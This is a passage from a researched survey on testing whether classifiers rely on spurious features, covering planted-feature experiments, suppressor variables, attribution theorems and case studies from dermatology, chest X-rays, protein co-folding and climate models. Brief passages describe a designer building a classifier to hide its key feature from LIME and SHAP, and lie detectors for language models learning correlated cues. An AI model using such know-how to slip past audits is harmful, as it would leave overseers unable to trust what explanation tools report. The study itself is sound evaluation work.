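| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

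Every planted correlation was perfect, but only magnet strength and orientation made the networks fail. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients and got test accuracy near 50% each time. The other features lowered test accuracy much less, and smaller training sets may explain part of that drop. The ethnicity version, for instance, had 4,974 training images, compared with 19,252 for the 400 patients in the first row. The networks seem to have relied on a correlated feature mainly when it was easier to detect than a tumour.

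People cannot tell by eye whether a scan came from a 1.5-tesla or a 3-tesla machine. The difference affects the whole image, so a heatmap would not single out a particular region. A tester would be unlikely to think of it unless she knew which machine had made each scan. This feature occurs in ordinary hospital data, unlike the blur in the earlier study. The networks relied on it almost completely.

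### Two features that compete

If two features both predict the label perfectly, a classifier could learn either. Informal experiments from 2026 measured which one it learns. A researcher gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, training texts in which, for example, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code, so the answers showed whether the classifier had learned language or code. The experiments covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and assigned each feature a strength, much like a chess rating:

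log-odds of following A rather than B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

In an invented example where language has a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, the odds of following language would be e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. Ratings fitted without a given pair of features predicted the winning feature in that pair 92.4% of the time when the whole model was fine-tuned, and 96.5% of the time for linear probes.

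The two kinds of classifier ranked the features differently, with a correlation of only 0.63. A little algebra explains what the probes did. Suppose that Spanish moves the model's average representation by a vector a, and English by −a, while code moves it by b and prose by −b. The training classes are then centred on a + b and −a − b, so a simple probe points along a + b. For Spanish prose, at a − b, its score is

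(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the representation further. Fine-tuning depended less on this distance and was much more sensitive than the probes to small inserted marks, such as one random string of characters. A probe trained on data with two correlated features may therefore learn one of them while a network fine-tuned on the same data learns the other. A tester who used the probe to find out what the network had learned would then get the wrong answer.

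Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features for both kinds of classifier, so a detector trained to find lies could easily learn a different feature that correlates with lying. These results need independent confirmation, because an AI system carried out most of the experiments and the researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, though the overall account was probably right.

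### Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

A sparse autoencoder might let a tester find a cue without naming it in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection, which researchers then inspect one by one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that these features depend on the autoencoder's training data. In one case they cite, researchers found a feature connected with refusing requests when they used chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to web text.

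Lee and colleagues also imagine a set of translations in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If a neuron causes the network to choose masculine words, the data cannot show whether it is responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be grammatically correct.

The same ambiguity would arise with planted ink. If every malignant mole in the autoencoder's training images had ink and no benign one did, the autoencoder could represent ink and malignancy with a single feature. To separate them, the tester would have to add benign moles with ink and malignant ones without it, which she would think of doing only if she already suspected the ink.

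### A correct model that relies on an unrelated input

So far, reliance on an irrelevant feature has counted as a fault. There is a simple exception. Suppose a model has to predict s from two inputs:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Here s and n are independent random quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The second input is uncorrelated with s, so it is useless for prediction by itself. But subtracting it from the first input gives s exactly (x₁ − x₂ = s).

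Without x₂, the best linear prediction has the form w·x₁ for some weight w. Its mean squared error is

E[(s − w(s + n))²] = (1 − w)² + w²

which is smallest at w = ½, where it equals ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. A model that ignored the unrelated input would therefore be much worse. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it helps a model to cancel noise in another input.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who are equally likely to have the disease. If healthy women have a level of 10, healthy men have a level of 13, and the disease adds 2, then a woman at 12 is ill but a man at 13 is healthy. No single cut-off works, so a good model has to use the patient's sex. A doctor who saw that sex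 affected the model's diagnosis might wrongly conclude that the disease was more common in one sex.

Skin photographs may contain suppressors too. A mole's colour in a photograph depends partly on the lighting, which a classifier could estimate from the healthy skin around the mole and correct for. If a tester darkened only that skin, the classifier's output would change. This would show that the classifier relies on healthy skin, but it would be a mistake to call that reliance a distortion.

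The blood-marker example also shows a gap in the broad sense of difference-making used for diagnosis, because the patient's sex would have been the same without the disease. Sex helps reveal the disease only when combined with the marker, which is often not enough by itself. A tester therefore has to check whether a feature bears on the disease given the other inputs, as well as on its own.

### Scoring explanation methods with suppressors

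Wilming and colleagues built artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels to test whether explanation methods mark suppressors. One of them, Stefan Haufe, had described the problem in 2014. The label affected two patches, at the upper left and lower left. A random distractor, unrelated to the label, affected the upper left patch and a third patch at the upper right. A good classifier can use the upper right patch, the suppressor, to measure the distractor and subtract it from the upper left. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and counted a pixel as important only if it had a statistical association with the label.

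Each method received a score from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) for how well it separated important pixels from the rest. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a pixel's values between images and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. SHAP, which divides the output among the features, did moderately well. The best methods, including one called the linear activation pattern, came close to perfect when the label's signal was strong.

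The pattern replaces each input's weight in the model with that input's covariance with the model's output. In the two-input example, the weights are 1 and −1, and the output is s. Since s has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, the pattern is (1, 0), which assigns 0 to the suppressor, x₂.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know. The weights correctly show that the model uses x₂, while the pattern shows which inputs are associated with the model's output. In Sullivan's terms, the benchmark scores methods on how well they describe the world, and it penalises methods that correctly describe the model. Because the benchmark's correct answers depend only on the data, a method could score well by correlating each pixel with the label, without examining the classifier.

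Suppressors can also appear without anyone designing them. *EXACT* (2024) describes a platform for benchmarking explanation methods in which smoothing spreads noise across neighbouring pixels, so background pixels carry information about the noise in the object. Explanation methods tend to mark those background pixels as important. Noise in real photographs often spreads across neighbouring pixels too.

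### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at determining how a model responds to changes in a feature. They consider one input x and let a feature j vary within a distance δ of its present value. The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours in that range, for example an output that stays constant and one that changes. The theorem has four conditions:

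- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the features' scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on some baseline inputs, such as a black image or the training set.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range being tested.
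- The possible models include ones that combine either behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the last. For any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between the two behaviours, it then follows that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting that a model responds to the feature, and specificity is its chance of correctly finding no response in a model that does not respond to it. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off.

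A model with a single input shows why. Let the input be the darkness of the ink, from 0 (none) to 1, and let the photograph have a darkness of 0.8. With a baseline of no ink, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(0.8) − f(0). Here are three invented models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output from 0.7 to 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | constant | 0 |
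| B | 50% | 50% | rises from 20% to 80% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | constant | 40 points |

Models A and B have the same attribution, although B responds strongly to small changes in darkness and A does not respond to them at all. Models A and C behave identically near 0.8 but have different attributions.

The theorem is less of a problem for a tester who wants to know what would happen if the ink were absent. If the method uses a single ink-free image as its baseline, the range she is interested in includes that baseline, so the third condition fails. For these three models, the attribution answers her question exactly, and for C it correctly gives an increase of 40 points. With several interacting features, the answer is no longer exact.

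The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so real networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple data tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, whereas ink covers many, so those results may be weak evidence about ink. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features together avoids it.

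Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and observing the output directly. This is the edited-input test, in which it is difficult to change only one thing at a time.

### Explanations as idealized models

Sullivan regards explanation methods as simplified models of a classifier, so their falsehoods too can be harmless or misleading. One of her examples of a misleading falsehood comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and its users later dropped the assumption.

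Her framework, SIDEs (for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), evaluates an explanation method in stages. Researchers state its purpose, justify the kind of simplification it makes, and choose a rule for deciding whether the simplification succeeds. They then check whether users understand the result. A method can fail at any stage, or because the stages do not fit together. Besides the rule about removing irrelevant features, Sullivan considers a rule called map, which requires the simplified model e to give the same output as the classifier b for every input:

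e(x) = b(x) for all x

Map alone is too weak, since two models can agree on every output and use different features. For instance, if every mole with a ragged border in the data had ink, a simplified model that used the border could match a classifier that used ink. Sullivan also allows a looser version of either rule, which has to hold only with a probability above some threshold. That might be enough for finding faults in a model, but a patient may want the actual reason for her diagnosis, which is not always the most probable one.

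Sullivan cites a planted-feature experiment in which Dylan Slack and colleagues played the part of a hostile designer, building a classifier so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal the feature that mattered most to it. Both methods query the classifier on altered inputs, so they can miss what it does on real inputs if it behaves differently on altered ones. A hospital testing a product from a vendor with something to hide should therefore not rely on these methods alone.

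Adebayo and colleagues' results show why the purpose matters. TCAV omits nearly everything about a network except its response to one named concept. That simplification is reasonable for checking a suspicion about tags but poor for finding out whether anything is wrong. Sullivan describes her framework's evaluation of LIME and SHAP as qualitative, and its rules still have to be turned into experiments.

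### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features tend to be easy cases. Adebayo and colleagues put the tag in one place, tied it to one class and counted a model as spurious only if it scored above 0.85. They excluded models that scored between 0.1 and 0.85, although moderate reliance may be common in practice. The networks in *SpurBreast* were trained on perfect correlations, whereas even Waterbirds has some waterbirds on land. Fine-tuned language models were also unusually sensitive to inserted strings, which are the easiest kind of cue to plant.

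A method's failure on such features is therefore more informative than its success. If heatmaps cannot distinguish a model that depends on a large tag from one that ignores it, they are unlikely to do better with a faint cue that the model uses only sometimes. Success with a tag gives little reason to expect success with magnet strength, which has no location or visible form. Some natural cues are exceptions because the testers already know about them. A dermatologist knows about surgical ink, for example, so she is more like the participants who were warned than those who were not.

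Someone testing a skin classifier can make the planted feature more like the one she is worried about. If she has the training data, she could add realistic ink to 60%, 80% or 95% of the malignant moles and to 40%, 20% or 5% of the benign ones, respectively, and train a copy of the classifier on each version. She could then repeat the experiment with fainter ink. She would record how often her method detected the ink at each level, and how often it gave a false alarm on a copy trained with ink on half of each class. She would then learn how strong a correlation has to be before the method can detect the classifier's reliance on the ink.

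## Case reports from medicine and the sciences

Researchers know what a model relies on in a planted-feature experiment because they arranged it, but with a working model they have to infer this from several imperfect tests and from what doctors or scientists already know about the target. They have made such inferences about classifiers of skin lesions and chest X-rays, models of how drugs bind to proteins, and climate models.

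### Skin lesions

In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues reported that the melanoma classifier Sullivan discusses, which they had trained on about 130,000 images, performed in line with 21 dermatologists. A year later, some of its developers described how it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so photographs with rulers showed cancer more often.

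In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how surgical ink affected a different network, which was approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared images of the same 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles recognised |
|---|---|---|
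| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 on the same lesions, so a difference in disease cannot explain the increase. The ink did not worsen the network's results on the melanomas, so a clinic that inked only melanomas would not have noticed the problem. The network did better on the cropped images than on images that never had ink, perhaps because cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame.

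*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021) avoided that side effect by adding digital rulers in several manufacturers' styles to images of 130 lesions. It concluded that rulers can make a network less accurate, mostly by causing false positives.

Each of these studies began with a suspected feature. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, instead measured how well a network could do without seeing the lesion at all. They trained new copies of a network on images from which they had removed more and more:

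- First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline.
- Then they covered the outline with a black box.
- Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which hides about 70% of the picture.

Bissoto and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, which is 50% for guessing. With the lesions blacked out, the AUC was still above 73%, only ten points lower than on the original images, according to *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020). Even with the largest boxes, the networks did much better than chance, including when they were trained on one image collection and tested on another. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%.

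Bissoto and colleagues point out that their networks beat dermatologists, who had an AUC of 67% in an earlier study. That comparison is unfair because the dermatologists judged different images. A standard medical checklist reached 91.7% on one of the two collections, a teaching atlas, so the atlas's cases were probably easier.

The researchers used a bigger box when a lesion was too big for the standard one, so the network could still recognise the largest lesions from the size of the box, and melanomas tend to be large. The surrounding skin may also carry real medical information, such as sun damage. As with language models trained on hypotheses alone, the result shows what a classifier can learn from the data without seeing the lesion, but not what it does when the lesion is visible.

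Bissoto and colleagues also ran one of the few tests for omissions. They gave a network the ordinary image plus a map of five patterns that dermatologists look for, and its performance did not improve. They suspect that the image collections had destroyed useful correlations. But the network may already have been able to find the patterns in the image, or the maps may have been too crude to help.

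In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five finished classifiers in 2023 to find out what information they use. The five were DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 classifier based on its original training data; ModelDerm, another academic model; two smartphone apps; and a copy of the design that won a 2020 competition.

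For each classifier, researchers trained image generators to make two versions of a photograph, one the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training penalised changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then described the differences between the versions without knowing which was which. Over thousands of images, the differences the dermatologists mentioned most often indicated what the classifier relied on.

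Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers. They usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated it as evidence against melanoma in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, reversing the role of a real difference-maker. ModelDerm's training images were all ordinary photographs.

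The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture, brown spots and pinkness. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's output more benign, by as much as 0.17, and made the Scanoma app's output more malignant. Both effects were in the same direction as in the generated images. An overall tint usually comes from the lighting or the camera, so this reliance is almost certainly a fault.

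Whether the classifiers should ignore hair is less clear. On Stanford HAI's website, co-author Roxana Daneshjou calls one classifier's association between hairiness and melanoma incorrect. But the paper notes that hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and brown spots may reflect age or sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. Dermatologists have no settled list of difference-makers to check these features against.

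Several classifiers treated darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy, but the generators' changes to the images could represent either a darker skin tone or dimmer light. The method can also miss patterns that dermatologists have no words for and features that are rare in the test images, possibly including rulers or ink.

### Chest X-rays

The metal token in Bell and Wang's example comes from a 2018 pneumonia study by John Zech and colleagues, but the heatmaps that highlighted it are only a small part of the study's evidence. Zech and colleagues suspected that their network was recognising which hospital an image came from and using that to guess how likely pneumonia was. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health.

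A network trained on images from both places had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate network could tell Mount Sinai's images from the NIH's more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that used only the hospital would therefore have done well on the combined data. If t is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and f the share of pneumonia-free images that do, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with ties counting half, has

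AUC = ½ (1 + t − f)

Mount Sinai supplied 42,396 images and the NIH 112,120. About 92% of the images with pneumonia and about 20% of those without it came from Mount Sinai, so ranking images by hospital, with no information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.86.

That calculation shows only that a shortcut was available. To test whether the network used it, Zech and colleagues varied the training data. When they sampled images so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital than at the other, the network did better at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. The images came from the same sources each time, so the difference in rates probably caused the gap.

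It remains unclear how much of the original drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 came from this shortcut. Indiana had fewer than 4,000 images, and only about 1% showed pneumonia, so its AUC is imprecise. The token's role is also uncertain, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a token that a network does not rely on.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers hurriedly built similar classifiers, often taking images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested such networks. The AUC was close to 1 on images from the collections used for training but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 at other hospitals. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the networks were using text markers at the edge of the X-ray and how patients were positioned.

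They also warned that a test at another hospital can miss such shortcuts. If the second hospital also takes its COVID-19 images in a different ward from its other images, with different markers, a network that relies on the markers will be accurate there too.

These networks are old, but the problem persists. In the 2025 study of averages across hospitals, models that did better on their original X-rays did worse on most X-rays from a new hospital system. Later experiments also found more possible cues. Networks can detect a patient's race in an X-ray, and those in *SpurBreast* relied on the MRI magnet's strength, which no one can see in the image.

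### Proteins and drugs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein and binding to the residues there. Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein and the position of the drug together. The best known, AlphaFold 3 (2024), places small molecules correctly in about 81% of cases on one common benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier model of its kind.

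A model might achieve this accuracy by placing a molecule where the atoms attract each other, or by placing it in a pocket where similar proteins in its training data had something. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, distinguished between these explanations by changing the pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit.

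The researchers started with a human protein called CDK2 and ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In the computer, they replaced the 11 residues touching ATP in three ways. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attractions between the protein and ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The third gave each position a residue very different in size and polarity from the original. In a separate test, they left the protein unchanged and altered ATP, whose negative charge normally helps hold it in a positively charged pocket.

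Masters and colleagues then ran physics simulations to estimate how often the molecule would be in the pocket. The table compares the simulations with the predictions of AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

| Change | Probability of binding in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Residues replaced with glycine | 0.42 | All keep it there |
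| Residues replaced with phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two keep it fully inside, the others shift it but stay close |
| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0.00 | Mostly unchanged |
| ATP's negative group made positive | 0.00 | Mostly unchanged |

The glycine test is much weaker evidence against a model than it appears, because ATP still touches the protein's backbone, which the mutations do not alter, and nothing blocks its way into the pocket. A model that still places ATP there may be right. The phenylalanine test is stronger evidence, because ATP was never bound in the simulation and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

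The simulations also change the interpretation of another test. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups, which are small but bulky enough to obstruct binding, to a sugar that binds to a different protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. In their own simulation, however, the probability of binding fell only from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, then to 0.06 with two. Chai-1 therefore moved the sugar out too soon, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out too gradually.

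The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the models may have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the mutations on the protein MEK1 bound to a drug, a complex that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models placed the drug almost correctly before the mutations and placed it in nearly the same position afterwards.

They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, slightly more than the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond. After the mutations, between 42% and 52% were still that close to the original position, so the model kept more than half of its correct placements. The researchers did not run simulations for these complexes, so nobody knows how many molecules should have moved.

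Masters and colleagues trace the problem partly to the input. Most co-folding models look up related proteins in a database before making a prediction. Changing a few residues leaves the protein's closest relatives the same, so the search is likely to return the same information. The training data may also contribute, because they consist largely of complexes in which the molecule is bound. The models must place the molecule somewhere, so they have no simple way to predict that it does not bind. Treating the molecule as bound would be a structural idealization whenever someone uses the model to find out whether a drug binds.

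In a June 2026 follow-up, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick looked at the shape of the protein itself. They mutated 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. With 40% of residues changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% changed, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

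The researchers compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with its own earlier ones and did not make the mutated proteins to see how they folded. Their best evidence comes from 15 proteins that experiments had already shown to switch shape when particular residues change. AlphaFold 3 mostly predicted the original shape for these too. ESMFold, which does not look up related proteins, was more sensitive to mutations, which fits the explanation Masters and colleagues give. But AlphaFold 3 was equally insensitive to mutations whether or not a protein had close relatives in its training data, so memorization of particular proteins cannot be the whole explanation.

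Smaller changes are also hard to predict. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured structures and found that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy at predicting how a single mutation deforms a protein, and were least accurate for the mutations that matter most.

Even so, the models can be very useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested them on molecules unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold 3 put 94% in the right part of the pocket, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. All these molecules bind to one protein, so the test shows that the models can handle new molecules, but not that their predictions would change if the pocket did.

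Drugs that bind at unusual sites provide a more natural version of the mutation test. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* tested models on zovegalisib, which binds to a hidden pocket away from the protein's ATP site. Every model put it in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* also found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 did worse on drugs that bind away from the usual site. These drugs resemble the images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, because a model that relies on the usual location will get them wrong.

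A related shortcut may affect predictions of which molecules bind to a protein. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 was better at identifying these molecules when they resembled those in a large database used to train it. It matched or outperformed a computationally intensive physics calculation on one protein but did worse than ordinary docking on another.

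### Climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often 100 kilometres or more across, too large to show individual storms. Developers can train a neural network on a finer simulation to predict how storms heat and moisten the air in each box. In 2019 Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton trained such a network for boxes 160 kilometres wide, using a simulation with a 4-kilometre grid. When they put the network into a climate model, the simulation crashed within a few days.

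The researchers measured how the network's output responded to small changes in each input and found that it relied heavily on atmospheric conditions more than 10 kilometres up. Those conditions vary closely with rainfall largely because storms carry heat and moisture upwards, so the network was using an effect of storms to predict them.

This does no harm while the network only makes predictions about recorded data. Inside a climate model, though, its predictions change the air it receives as input at the next step. Suppose an error in humidity high in the atmosphere leads the network to predict too much storm activity, which makes the humidity error 10% larger at each step. After 50 steps, the error will be about 117 times its original size (1.1⁵⁰).

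When Brenowitz and Bretherton removed the high-altitude inputs, the crashes stopped, although the simulated climate still drifted slowly away from the correct state. But the upper atmosphere influences what happens below, for example because high clouds trap heat, so a network without those inputs may omit real difference-makers.

In 2024 Fernando Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues chose the inputs with a statistical method that keeps an input only if it is still related to the output after allowing for the other inputs. Climate simulations with the resulting networks were stable and closely reproduced those of the detailed model. Removing the supposedly spurious inputs made the networks simpler and more plausible, but in climates unlike the training data they did only about as well as networks that used every input. The method can also choose the wrong inputs, for example if an unmeasured variable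 affects both an input and the output.

### Where the tests agreed and clashed

The two tests of pinkness in skin images support each other because they have different weaknesses. The image generators might have changed several features together, whereas the colour shift changed only colour. Most other features in the audit had no such check, because nobody can reliably add hair or change a pigment pattern without altering something else. In the protein studies, the results for mutated pockets and for drugs with unusual binding sites both suggest that the models are biased towards familiar pockets. The test with unusual binding sites is especially useful because the correct answer comes from a measured structure.

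Bissoto and colleagues' experiments showed that networks could classify lesions from images in which the lesion was hidden, and the later audit found that classifiers responded most often to the lesion's pigment. Both can be true, since a network may not need the background when the lesion is visible. A developer who had only the first result might discard a classifier that mainly uses the right features, while relying on the audit alone might lead them to overlook how much the background can contribute.

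Accuracy on new data did not reliably predict the other results. The co-folding models did very well on the 557 Mac1 complexes, whose ligands bind in the usual pocket, but failed on zovegalisib, which binds elsewhere. Among the skin classifiers, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which images looked malignant, although others were more accurate.

Independent knowledge mattered most where the obvious expectation was wrong. Without the simulations, Masters and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt that ATP should leave the pocket lined with glycine. Those simulations are also models, with approximate forces and only three runs each, so laboratory measurements would provide a better check. Common sense is enough to judge the metal token in the X-rays, but for hair and sun-damaged skin, researchers would need to find out whether these features help predict melanoma among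 patients whose lesions look alike.

The climate case also shows why a model's purpose must be known before judging its use of an input. A doctor can properly use an effect of a disease to diagnose it, and a weather analyst could use moisture high in the atmosphere to work out where it had rained. The same input caused problems in the climate model because the network was meant to produce the storms' effects, and it had learned to treat one of those effects as a cause.

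## What theory says a passed test can establish

A tester adds ink to photographs of moles, and a skin classifier's output does not change. To judge how much evidence this pass provides that the classifier is faithful, she needs to know how many unfaithful classifiers would also pass and whether a faithful classifier must pass.

### Equal accuracy, different models

Developers usually choose a model by its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on such examples. These models may behave very differently from one another on data from other sources, and the developer can't use held-out accuracy to choose between them.

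A standard model of epidemics shows how this happens. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Here are two invented diseases:

| Disease | β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
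| B | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Early case counts fit both diseases equally well, so which one the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point. Fitting the early counts more accurately would not help. Epidemiologists tell the diseases apart with other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and its accuracy on one kind of damage did not predict its accuracy on another.

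They also pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MultiNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets. Their HANS scores varied far more, and the rank correlation between their scores on HANS and on that test set was only 0.07. Even between HANS and a separate word-overlap test, the correlation was only about 0.2.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or learning method. If a developer retrains the skin classifier, he therefore has to repeat the ink test even if he has changed nothing in the design. A pass on ink also gives little reason to expect a pass on rulers. (The weak correlations come from near-identical copies, however. Larger models trained on more data have tended to improve on many stress tests together.)

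Underspecification differs from the case in which a spurious feature makes a model more accurate. The paper's example of that case is Winkler and colleagues' study of surgical ink. The doctor who inked a mole may have known something the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate model for that clinic's photographs has to use the ink. A developer who wants a faithful model must then accept lower accuracy on those photographs.

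In an underspecified problem, removing a model's reliance on a spurious feature may not reduce its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. The versions relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamp predicted equally well on ordinary data. Tests of reliance are necessary in such cases because accuracy cannot identify the better model, but they are not sufficient, since the models that pass may still differ in ways nobody has tested.

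### When a model should ignore a feature

The ink test assumes that a faithful classifier's output would stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this requirement exact. Let Z be a feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

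f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Outside the laboratory, a tester never sees the same mole photographed with and without ink at the same moment. She can edit the picture, or she can look for a pattern that an invariant model would leave in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that the right pattern depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. A film reviewer writes the text to explain the star rating, so the label causes the text.

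| How the data arose | An invariant model's output is independent of Z |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | among examples with the same label |
| The features cause the label, and a common cause links Z to the label | over all examples |
| The features cause the label, and the choice of examples links Z to the label | among examples with the same label, if the link is purely spurious |

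Melanoma affects how a mole looks, so the first row applies. Suppose 80 of 100 inked moles are malignant and 20 of 100 clean ones are. A classifier that ignores ink flags 90% of malignant moles and 10% of benign ones, whether inked or not. It therefore flags 74 of the inked moles and 26 of the clean ones. A tester who expected equal rates over all moles would wrongly conclude that the classifier used the ink. She should compare inked benign moles with clean benign ones, where both rates are 10%.

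This comparison is harder to interpret in a real clinic. Doctors ink the benign moles that look worrying, and a classifier that examines only the mole will tend to give those moles higher scores. Even a perfectly invariant model would then give different outputs for inked and clean benign moles. The theory of Veitch and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the parts of the input that Z does not affect have no further association with Z, and they warn that their training method discards useful information when the assumption fails. Winkler and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing images of the same lesions.

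Where the theory applies, the pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Ink could raise the output for some benign moles and lower it for others so that inked and uninked benign moles have the same distribution of scores, even though the ink changed the score of every inked mole.

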